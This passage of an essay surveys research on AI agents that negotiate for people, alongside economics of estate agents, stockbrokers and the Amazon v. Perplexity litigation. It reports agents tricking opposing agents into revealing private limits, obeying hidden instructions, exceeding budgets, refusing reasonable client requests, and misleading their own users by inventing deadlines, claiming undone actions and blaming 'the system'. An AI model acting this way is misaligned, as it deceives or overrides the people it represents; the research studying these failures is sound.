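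The instructions also differed. An order to negotiate hard requires dominance but not coldness, and a Claude model given one may well stay polite. Dominance earned a little extra in the chair negotiations too, so a small advantage for ruthless agents in Project Swap would contradict the tournament only if those agents were also unpleasant to deal with.

The difference in models may also have mattered. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to forget everything it knew about negotiation, so it had little besides the entrant's text to guide it. Claude had no such instruction, so habits from its training could weaken the effect of a sentence or two about toughness. Project Deal was also small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

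Project Swap provides better evidence on cause and effect, but it covers only book swaps among colleagues. The tournament more closely resembles a single negotiation over a lease or a job, where failure has serious consequences. Its results favour an agent that is friendly and firm about its client's main interests.

### Tricking the other side's agent

One of the agents that claimed the most value in the tournament did so partly by tricking opposing agents into revealing private information about their bargaining positions. A person would probably have found the request for this information improper, as Walsh notes. But developers build language models to follow instructions, and some have trouble telling whose to follow.

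A leak like this can decide a negotiation. If the buyer of the bicycle learns that the seller would accept $40, he can offer $41 and keep $39 of the $40 surplus. The seller still gains $1 and has no reason to suspect a leak.

Opponents' ratings put the deceptive agent in the bottom 12 percent of all agents for the impression it left, which lowered its overall standing in the tournament. But few real sales include such ratings. A company that expects to deal with a customer only once has less reason to worry about leaving a bad impression, particularly if only the customer's agent notices the deception.

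Once one side can gain this way, both have to spend money on it, even though neither side's effort adds to the surplus. Developers train their agents to resist known tricks, and attackers look for new ones. Attackers can often practice in private, because anyone can rent many of the models that consumer agents run on. A trick that works once may then work on every agent built on that model until its maker fixes the problem for all of them.

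Defences can also disrupt ordinary business. Li and Shi found that some agents refused reasonable requests from their own clients. Newer models are probably harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, but the tricks will also improve beyond those of 2025.

A seller who would take $40 can tell her agent that its limit is $50 and that it must ask her before going lower. Her agent then can't reveal the $40 figure, whatever tactics the other agent uses, because it doesn't know it. However, she may be interrupted occasionally, or lose a sale if she answers too late.

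### Strong and weak agents in a shop

Vaccaro and colleagues kept the model fixed, while Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, varied the model and gave both sides standard instructions. Their agents haggled over real products, from electronic devices to cars and houses. The researchers told both sides the retail price but only the seller the wholesale cost, which they had estimated with a model. The buyer made the first offer and had a budget, which varied across negotiations from 20 percent above the retail price down to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles, against each other and against themselves. The models, which range from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, are all old by now.

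According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 percent more than when both sides had equally good agents, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit. The figures differ partly because the first is a percentage of the price and the second a percentage of the profit. Suppose a phone costs the shop $800 and normally sells for $950. If a weak agent sells it for $930, the price falls by 2 percent and the shop's profit by 13 percent.

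The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, even when both effects are measured in the same units. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal the two effects were about equal. One possible reason for the difference is that the shop's agent could cite a retail price and only it knew how far below that price it could go, whereas an office worker selling a ten-year-old folding bicycle has no retail price to cite. If this pattern holds for newer models, a customer facing a strong shop agent would gain little from upgrading their own agent.

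Zhu and colleagues also found the trade-off between good terms and finished deals seen in the tournament. GPT-3.5 and the small models from Alibaba's Qwen family sold a lot at thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but lost many sales. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and volume, and made about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

Vaccaro and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini. If that model tends to hold out until talks fail, part of the benefit of warmth may come from correcting this habit, and a model that closes deals more readily might gain less from warmth.

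Some agents didn't follow their instructions. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it. Some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost, and some pairs of agents kept talking without ever agreeing. Agents with large budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, although they had been told to get the lowest price they could. Deng and colleagues' early agents made a similar mistake with minimum prices. A buyer with $1,200 to spend might get a better price by telling the agent the budget is $900.

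Models have improved a lot since then, so these failures are a poor guide to how often current agents overspend. But Project Deal showed that stronger models still have an advantage over weaker ones. Users also don't have to rely on a model to respect a budget, since a payment card with a $500 limit would have blocked the $900 purchase.

### How much to leave to the agent

In all these experiments the agent acted alone once the bargaining had begun. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let people decide how much of the bargaining to hand over to an agent. This is Kehang Zhu, not Shenzhe Zhu, who led the shopping study. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player had different private values for the chips. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined.

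Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI. As an adviser, the AI suggested a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for the player, who could not undo it. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. The table shows their gains, and those of earlier groups that had no AI, as a share of what perfect trading would have produced.

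| | Share of possible gains | Players who would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53.7% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

People liked the adviser best, but they got their best results with the delegate. On their own, people tend to propose cautious, even swaps. The AI proposed bigger, more lopsided trades that suited both sides. The delegate's proposals went out unchanged, while players with an adviser sent its proposals unchanged only 71 percent of the time.

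The players who did not use the delegate may have gained most. When a delegate was available, those who made all their own offers earned 21.6 percent more than players in the groups without AI, because they received better offers from everyone else. Users of the delegate also gained, but less. One person's better agent can help the others in this way when there are deals to find that benefit both sides, but not in a dispute over price alone.

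The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Both the group result and the result for non-users lose statistical significance after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Non-users also chose not to use the AI, so they might have been better players to begin with. The games with an adviser are somewhat at odds with that explanation, because non-users there did slightly worse than people without AI.

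Keeping the user involved looks better in the study by Pan and colleagues than in *Choose Your Agent*. Their agents earned 13.7 percent more on average when they could consult a user during the negotiation than when they had the same preferences in writing. When they could consult a user, they also conceded in smaller steps and made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. A conversation at the start produced about half of this gain in earnings. There was no gain when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you".

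The kind of negotiation may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues found large gains when the two sides divided something fixed (36 percent in a simple sale and 26 percent in splitting $100). They found no gains in two games where players divided several kinds of items and valued them differently, which is much closer to trading chips. An involved user seems to make an agent hold out longer, which wins it a larger share of the surplus but does not help it find more surplus. Only one side had a user in these tests, so much of the gain came from the other side's share and might cancel out if both sides had one. A real person might also be less patient than the AI models that played the users.

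Agents also committed more misconduct when their users were involved. False or misleading statements and similar lapses towards the other side rose from 2.6 percent of runs to 5.5 percent. Misconduct towards the agent's own user, such as inventing deadlines or claiming to have done things it had not done, appeared in 14.3 percent. The figure was still 8.6 percent when the user only ever said "I'll leave it to you", and this passive involvement earned the user no extra money. In one of those runs, the agent announced a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

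### Why better agents cannot close every good deal

Most of the failed negotiations in Vaccaro's tournament were avoidable. A signed lease was worth around 5,500 points to the two sides together, and a failure gave them 1,000. Better agents should be able to reach agreement in many of these cases.

Part of the difficulty for negotiating agents is coordination. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bought materials from a shared stock for their own projects, and neither got anything if their combined orders exceeded the stock. Each model could solve the puzzles alone when it had all the information. But pairs found the best joint plan in only 70 percent of rounds when their goals were fully compatible, and in 33 percent when their goals conflicted sharply. They stuck to early proposals, split things equally when an unequal split was better,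 and lost track of what they had agreed. Pairs that could talk still did far better than pairs that couldn't, and stronger models may well overcome these problems.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, considers a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. Neither can be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. The paper proves that if both sides act in their own interest, no bargaining procedure can produce a trade every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and any exchange of messages between two AI agents.

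In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for $100, the example can describe the bicycle sale. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

Suppose the buyer honestly writes down his value, and the seller's cost is $50. If she is honest too, she sells half the time, at an average price of $62.50. That is a profit of $12.50 per sale, or $6.25 on average, counting failed deals as zero. If she demands $66.67 instead, she sells only a third of the time, but the average price rises to $75, so she makes $25 per sale and $8.33 on average. Exaggerating raises her profit, although it prevents some deals in which both would have gained. The buyer has the same reason to understate his value.

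When each side exaggerates as well as it can, given what the other does, they can settle into this pattern:

buyer's offer = ⅔*v* + 1/12

seller's demand = ⅔*c* + 1/4

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's demand only if the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, *v − c*, is at least 1/4. With a value of $80 and a cost of $40, the buyer offers $61.67, the seller demands $51.67, and they trade at $56.67. With a value of $60 and a cost of $50, the buyer offers $48.33 and the seller demands $58.33, so they don't trade and lose the $10 of surplus that a sale would have created.

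To find the total loss, let *x* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. Small differences are more common than large ones, and the likelihood of a difference *x* is proportional to 1 − *x*. The average gain if every worthwhile trade happened, and the average gain with the 1/4 threshold, are

∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6 and ∫¹₁⸝₄ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64.

The procedure achieves 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible gains from trade. About 44 percent of the worthwhile trades fail, but each is worth less than $25, so together they contain only 16 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this example.

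More skilful agents would not raise the 84 percent, because the calculation already assumes that both sides bargain as well as possible. Completely honest agents would not solve the problem either, because a seller who knows her agent will report her figure truthfully has a reason to give the agent a false one.

The limit loosens when its conditions change. A marketplace could subsidise trades, although somebody would have to pay for that. If the prices of similar bicycles are public, each side has less to hide. And when there are many buyers and sellers, anyone who exaggerates risks losing the trade to a competitor, so they have less reason to exaggerate and fewer good deals fail.

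## Whose interest property agents and stockbrokers serve

Skill and tactics help a principal only if the representative uses them on the principal's behalf. Estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, which gives economists an unusually good way to check this. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared those sales with the ones estate agents handled for clients. The estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

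The data covered 98,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 homes owned by estate agents. The comparison controlled for location, characteristics and condition, according to NBER's short summary of the study, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*

### What an extra $10,000 is worth

The likely reason is the commission. The seller typically paid 6 percent of the price, half to their own estate agent and half to the buyer's. According to NBER, each estate agent passed about half of their 3 percent to their firm and kept 1.5 percent. If a house sells for $310,000 instead of $300,000, the seller keeps another $9,400 and the seller's estate agent another $150.

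Suppose a seller receives an offer of $300,000, and the estate agent thinks that waiting ten more days would bring $310,000. Waiting means more advertising and more Saturdays showing the house. If the agent would rather avoid that work than earn another $150 in commission, it is in their interest to tell the client that $300,000 is a good offer and might not last. An agent selling their own house would keep roughly $9,500 of the extra $10,000, and so would wait.

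A steeper commission would bring the two interests closer together. An estate agent who received a tenth of everything above $290,000 would earn $1,000 from the better offer. But someone has to set the $290,000 threshold, and the estate agent, who best knows what the house is worth, gains if it is too low.

The comparison doesn't prove that anyone misled a client. Estate agents might own better houses in ways the data don't record, or be in less of a hurry to move. But Levitt and Syverson found that the gap was larger where estate agents had a greater information advantage over their clients. Neither better houses nor patience would obviously produce that pattern, so I think poor advice probably explains much of the gap.

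### Steering and serving both sides

The buyer's estate agent has a different conflict. In most of the United States, the seller's side used to set the buyer's agent's commission and advertise it in the local listing database. The agent could see that one house would pay 3 percent and a similar one 2 percent, which created a reason for steering, meaning guiding clients towards the options that pay the representative more.

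Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, looked for steering in about 650,000 listings in eastern Massachusetts. Houses whose sellers offered the buyer's estate agent less than 2.5 percent were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer. The researchers considered whether these sellers were less keen or had hired estate agents who made less effort, but concluded that buyers' estate agents were avoiding the houses. Steering would also help keep commissions uniform, since a seller who offered less could expect fewer visitors. Riedl and Desai's AI agent was also steering when it bought the $450 item because the agent's maker had an arrangement with the seller.

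Sometimes one estate agent, or two from the same firm, represent both the buyer and the seller, and the firm keeps both halves of the commission. This can be sensible, because agents may know their own firm's houses best and find a good match among them. Han and Hong (2020) tried to separate good matches from self-interest, and estimated that about a third of deals within one firm happened because agents promoted the firm's listings. Agents did this more when the firm rewarded them for it, and less when clients were more aware of the incentive.

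Most American states allow one property agent to represent both the buyer and the seller if both consent. The clients then pay for two representatives but in effect hire a mediator, because the agent can no longer push hard for either of them or tell the buyer that the seller would take less.

In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body for estate agents, agreed to pay $418 million to settle lawsuits over commissions. Since that August, sellers' estate agents can no longer use the listing databases to advertise the share of the commission that the buyer's estate agent would receive. Buyers must also sign an agreement stating their estate agent's fee before touring a house with that estate agent. Sellers can still pay the fee if they offer it outside the databases.

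The average commission for a buyer's estate agent was about 2.4 percent both when the rules took effect and a year later, according to Redfin, a property brokerage. This comparison can't show what would have happened without the settlement. But buyers who are short of cash have good reason to want the seller to keep paying, since they can borrow a fee included in the price as part of the mortgage. And an estate agent can still ask about the fee by phone before arranging a visit.

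### More estate agents, same service

High commissions don't necessarily make estate agents rich. In *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2003) compared American cities where housing was cheap with those where it was expensive. Estate agents charged about 6 percent everywhere, though selling a $400,000 house takes little more work than selling a $200,000 one.

Suppose two cities each have 1,000 home sales a year, but houses cost twice as much in the second. In the first, commissions come to $12 million, which supports 200 estate agents at $60,000 each. In the second, they come to $24 million. If estate agents there earned $120,000, people would leave other jobs to join them until there were 400, each earning $60,000 and selling two or three houses a year instead of five. Sellers would pay an extra $12 million for 200 more agents, many of whom would spend most of their time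 looking for clients.

The real cities followed this pattern. Where land prices rose, the share of people working as estate agents rose too, each agent sold fewer houses per hour, and their real earnings stayed the same. Hsieh and Moretti could not rule out that service also improved, but buyers spent only slightly longer searching in expensive cities. The agents compete for clients in something like an arms race, and the clients bear the cost.

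AI agents need far less labour per client than human agents, so they wouldn't waste as many working hours. But makers paid a percentage commission could still spend it on advertising instead of better service.

### What the law can detect

An estate agent usually has a legal duty of loyalty to the client, called a fiduciary duty. This duty works best against betrayals that leave evidence. If an agent secretly buys a client's house through a cousin and resells it at a profit, the property records show it, and a court can make the agent hand over the profit. A court can do little about an agent who told a client that a merely decent offer was good, because an honest agent might have said the same in any single sale. Economists needed data on 98,000 sales to detect the pattern.

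Clients learn from disclosure that a conflict exists, but not whether it affected the advice. Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Han and Hong's findings are more encouraging, since clients who understood the incentive seemed to get less self-interested service. Disclosure may not be much use unless clients understand how the conflict affects the advice and have another option.

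Stockbrokers have a duty that is easier to measure, called best execution. An American broker must use reasonable diligence to get the customer the most favourable price available under market conditions. Shares of one company are identical and exchanges publish prices continuously, so an investigator can compare what a customer paid with the prices available at that moment. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, accused the broker Robinhood of sending orders to trading firms that paid it unusually well and gave its customers worse prices. It said customers lost $34.1 million, even after subtracting what they saved on commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

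Anyone with enough money can compare brokers by placing the same order with several of them at the same time. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 orders this way for *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2022). Buying a share and selling it again cost 0.07 percent on average in the best account and 0.46 percent in the worst, or $7 against $46 on a $10,000 purchase. Payments from trading firms to the brokers did not explain the differences. A customer who used disclosures to avoid brokers that took those payments could therefore have ended up with one whose trades cost more.

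The duty of best execution covers the price of a trade, so a broker can fulfil it even when the customer buys a share they should not have bought. The duty is also hard to extend to houses or second-hand bicycles, because each one is different and there is no identical sale to compare its price with.

Property agents and stockbrokers take licensing exams before they start work. The exams keep out people who don't know the rules, and the threat of losing a licence gives the rest a reason to follow them. But an exam can't show what a person will do when honest advice costs them money. The Chicago estate agents who sold their own homes for more than their clients' were also licensed.

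### Certificates for AI agents

Colliander reported that the Project Swap researchers proposed an understanding test alongside certification. The test would detect an agent that knows too little about its principal's taste in books, but not a disloyal one. Someone who knows exactly what a client wants and how much they would pay is well placed to exploit them.

Another proposal, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), advises public services and companies to verify an AI agent's identity by its digital signature and check that its permission covers the exact action. They should also set their own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before any irreversible action, and send the person a receipt. These checks would stop an impostor or an agent that exceeds its mandate, but the steered $450 purchase would pass all of them because the user authorised it.

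Checking that an agent followed its rules may not settle a disagreement either. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that estimate an item's value from different information. The seller of the bicycle would accept $40. Suppose the buyer and seller both tell their agents to insist on at least half of the surplus. The seller's agent estimates that the bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer, so it asks for $60. The buyer's agent estimates $70, so it won't go above $55. They don't trade, although both applied the same fair rule honestly. In Xie's model, verification makes a deal possible in such cases only if it covers the point in dispute, here the bicycle's value to the buyer.

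### Training an agent to keep a secret

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat loyalty as control over information. A loyal agent keeps the other side from working out its principal's private facts and doesn't let that side's claims displace the evidence it should rely on. They built 10,298 test and training cases, including rent negotiations, complaints and financial advice. In one rent negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget.

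To train an agent against leaks, they have it write several replies to the same message. A second model plays the other side. It starts with none of the principal's private facts and tries to reconstruct them from each reply. A third model scores how much the second recovered, giving serious secrets more weight, and how far the reply advanced the principal's task. The agent's reward is

reward = usefulness − ½ × leakage,

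where both scores run from 0 to 1. A perfectly useful reply that gives away every secret earns 0.5. A refusal that reveals nothing and achieves nothing earns 0, so the agent can't do well by staying silent. Training makes the replies that beat the average of their group more likely.

For manipulation, the agent reads a mix of sound evidence and planted claims, such as fake endorsements, and then chooses between options. It earns the most for choosing correctly and citing only sound evidence. The table shows the results on new cases, in percent.

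| Model | Leakage | Usefulness | Right choice despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before → after training | 58 → 19 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | 37 → 6 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 71 |
| Marin-8B, before → after | 57 → 13 | 51 → 62 | 52 → 80 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19 | 65 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11 | 66 | 88 |

The three trained models are small, but two of them leaked less than GPT-5.5. They still fell for manipulation more often than the two large models. The gains don't seem to depend on lying, since at most 3.1 percent of the replies Huang and colleagues checked contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. Two of the trained models kept more than 80 percent of their reduction in leakage against an opponent they had not faced in training. Training Qwen on school mathematics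 alone made it worse at both keeping secrets and resisting manipulation, so getting better at another task doesn't automatically make a model more loyal.

The opponent did not learn during training, though, and a real one would look for new approaches. The cases are also simpler than much real bargaining because the agent never needs to reveal a private fact to complete its task. The bicycle buyer, by contrast, can't arrange delivery without hinting that he has no way to fetch the bicycle. Revealing this weakens his position a little but also creates $10 of surplus, so a good representative would mention it. An agent that had learned to guard every such fact might miss the deal.

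### Agents under pressure from institutions

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns duties from agency law into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The AI agent acts for a person against a refund desk, an insurer, a hospital's billing department or, in some cases, another person's agent. The test has 252 situations, each played under seven tactics. In one, an institution says its offer is final and can't be appealed, when it can. In another, the other side's message contains hidden instructions to the agent.

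The agent has a mandate with two limits. For the bicycle, it might be free to accept anything above $60, but have to ask its principal first between $40 and $60 and refuse anything lower. In 30 percent of the scenarios, the principal raises the minimum partway through. In 10 percent, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away. The other side follows a fixed script. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and doesn't change its offer.

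Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that obtained, on average over all the scenarios, 70 percent of the surplus available to a faithful agent. When it followed the same strategy but added a sentence stating its principal's limit, it obtained nothing.

An agent succeeds on the main measure if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The rule-based agent succeeded in 92 percent of the scenarios, although Liu designed it knowing how the scenarios worked. The 17 AI models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations and obeyed hidden instructions in 5 to 57 percent of the cases that contained them.

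Of the agreements the models reached, 48 percent breached at least one duty. The models that closed the most deals also tended to be the most faithful, so the deal rate is useful for choosing a model but not very useful for judging whether a particular deal was sound. Giving one of the models better instructions, or a software guard that checked its actions, did not help much.

The best current agents would probably do better than these numbers suggest. Liu tested only open-weight models, most of them fairly small, and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. The scripted opponent also exploits a leak more aggressively than AI opponents usually do. But cheap consumer agents may well run on models like these, and a company that disputes thousands of bills has reason to write an equally aggressive script.

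Both studies test whether the other side can trick an agent or extract information from it. The estate agents in Chicago were presumably competent enough to keep a client's secrets, but their fee gave them a reason to sell too early. Neither study gives the AI agent or its maker anything to gain from a bad deal, so a high score on either test is no evidence that the agent would resist that temptation.

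### When the maker serves both sides

An estate agent who represents both sides does so one sale at a time and usually needs their consent, whereas the maker of an AI model may represent both sides in thousands of negotiations at once without the people involved knowing. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* offers to help retail, travel and telecom companies build AI agents for shoppers and for merchants. People can also use Claude as their own agent, so it could end up bargaining with itself. If one maker supplied the agents for half of all buyers and half of all sellers, and they met at random, it would be on both sides of about a quarter of deals.

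Two copies of a model needn't share anything but their training. Each sees only its own client's instructions, and under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not represent the other party's interests. This separation protects secrets, but it may not stop both copies from favouring the company that runs them. Estate agents from one firm are also separate people, and Han and Hong found that they still promoted the firm's own listings when it paid them to.

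How an AI agent's maker earns its money matters more. A company that charges a flat subscription earns the same whether the bicycle sells for $45 or $75, so it lacks an estate agent's reason to hurry a sale. But if merchants pay the maker a fee per sale, it again has an incentive to steer users. Even without such a fee, a hospital chain may be a far more valuable customer than any of its patients, which could give the maker a reason to favor the chain.

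A maker that favoured one side would also risk its reputation if anyone found out. But participants in Anthropic's market showed little sign of noticing when they had a weaker agent, and a slight bias would be at least as hard to spot.

The maker also has to decide how considerate its agents should be, which affects both clients. According to 凤凰网, which cites the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair outcome, and is working on norms for negotiations between models. The company wants its agents to be sceptical of the other side without becoming paranoid. Sensible norms could save both clients from pointless fights, but they could also commit a client to concessions that the maker chose. That is a reason to publish the norms and let people decide whether they want an agent that follows them.

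The most promising reply is that AI agents are much easier to test than estate agents. Nobody can have the same estate agent sell the same house twice, once with a commission and once without. But an outside tester could give an AI agent the same purchase a thousand times, tell it in half of the trials that one seller pays its maker, and compare how often it picks that seller in each half. The tester would need access to the version customers use, and would have to repeat the test whenever the maker changed the model or its instructions.

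## Companies that bargain with personal agents and companies that block them

A loyal agent is useful only where companies will deal with it. The American radio programme Marketplace reported in *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) that by November 2026 some online shops accepted customers' AI agents while others, including Amazon, blocked them. Amazon is also suing Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. The case is an early test of whether customers may send software to shop for them.

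### What shopping agents do

Meta, OpenAI and several other AI companies now offer agents that shop for people. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, visits ordinary shopping sites and can buy what users ask for. Pine AI's agent disputes bills with companies after a purchase.

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser the company released in 2025. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), an opinion by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how it works. Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome. When the user asks for a desk lamp, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant follows them in the browser, inside the user's Amazon account.

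A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a short piece of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it told the company again afterwards. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

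### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year by doing so. The time that employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet cost Amazon much more than that.

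Amazon had a helpful precedent. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks and sent messages through their Facebook accounts. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). No court had yet applied that rule to AI agents. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site. The appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case.

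Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's computers, because Amazon sends its pages to the user's machine and only screenshots of them reach Perplexity. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a delivery address at checkout, and said any intention behind a purchase is the user's. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next. It argued that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct it and Perplexity itself had written that it "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

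On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool and the user as the one who accesses Amazon with it. The Restatement of Agency also treats computer programs as tools. The digital-rights group EFF, whose technical description of Comet the judges quoted, had argued for much the same view. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity break in.

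Amazon had also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that customers would then think less of Amazon. The court found this harm rather abstract, since the customers had chosen to use the Assistant. The worry about quality is fair, but a bad choice mostly hurts the customer, who can stop using the agent.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint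 of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a great deal because the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's computers.

### May a customer send a representative?

The appeals court answered only part of this question. It held that, under hacking law, a customer who sends the Assistant to Amazon is visiting Amazon. But the ruling does not require Amazon to serve the Assistant, and the judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does.

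Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". A contract binds the people who made it, so Amazon's most direct claim is against its own customers, but it presumably doesn't want to sue them. To succeed against an agent's maker, Amazon would probably have to show that the maker also accepted the terms or wrongly led customers to break them.

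Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon's comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to its own customers and can damage the restaurant's reputation by delivering cold meals. An agent that buys one lamp for one person is more like a friend who goes to the shop for them, though millions of people using the same agent would change how the shop works.

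Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the relationship with customers. Amazon has its own shopping agents and would lose some of that control if people stopped looking at its pages. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Airlines for America, the National Retail Federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla all filed briefs in the Perplexity case, so many other industries evidently expect the outcome to affect them.

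When an agent identifies itself, a shop can more easily check whom it is dealing with, which is why Loosemore recommends verified signatures. But the shop can also refuse the agent more easily, and an agent's maker has little reason to identify it if doing so gets its users shut out. A law that required agents to identify themselves would therefore let every shop block them, unless it also limited the grounds for refusal. Each refusal leaves the customer with fewer alternatives to bargain with, so an agent that can visit only three of the ten shops selling a lamp is in a weaker position, however good its model is.

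### Bringing an agent or borrowing one

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies as a bowling alley supplies shoes. When Muse shops at a retailer, it is an agent the customer has brought, whereas Amazon's own shopping agent is a bowling-shoe agent.

A brought agent can carry its user's preferences from shop to shop and compare them all. The shop cannot see or change the agent's instructions, but it may slow the agent down or give it less information than the shop's own software gets. A borrowed agent is easy to start using and has direct access to the platform's data, such as what is in stock, but users cannot take it with them when they leave. It may also steer them towards whatever earns the platform most, as some estate agents did, or never mention that another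 shop is cheaper.

Shops also have reasons to admit customers' agents. They save the cost of running their own and carry less of the blame when a customer's agent makes a mistake. A small shop that few people visit probably gains most, because an agent that checks every shop will find it. A shop where most people already begin their search has more to lose when agents compare it with others. In 2025, according to press reports cited by Shahidi and colleagues, Walmart was preparing for AI shopping agents and planned one of its own, while Shopify, whose software runs many smaller shops, had set limits on agents that buy for people. Shahidi and colleagues also say platforms may eventually admit customers' agents only if they go through the platform's own agent.

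If the agents customers bring can move freely between companies, competition should get stronger. Agents make searching easier, so demand moves to better or cheaper products, and producers learn that they earn more from quality than from persuasion. But many price differences between shops survived the internet, which economists had expected to eliminate them. They survived partly because sellers made their offers harder to compare, and sellers may find ways to confuse agents too.

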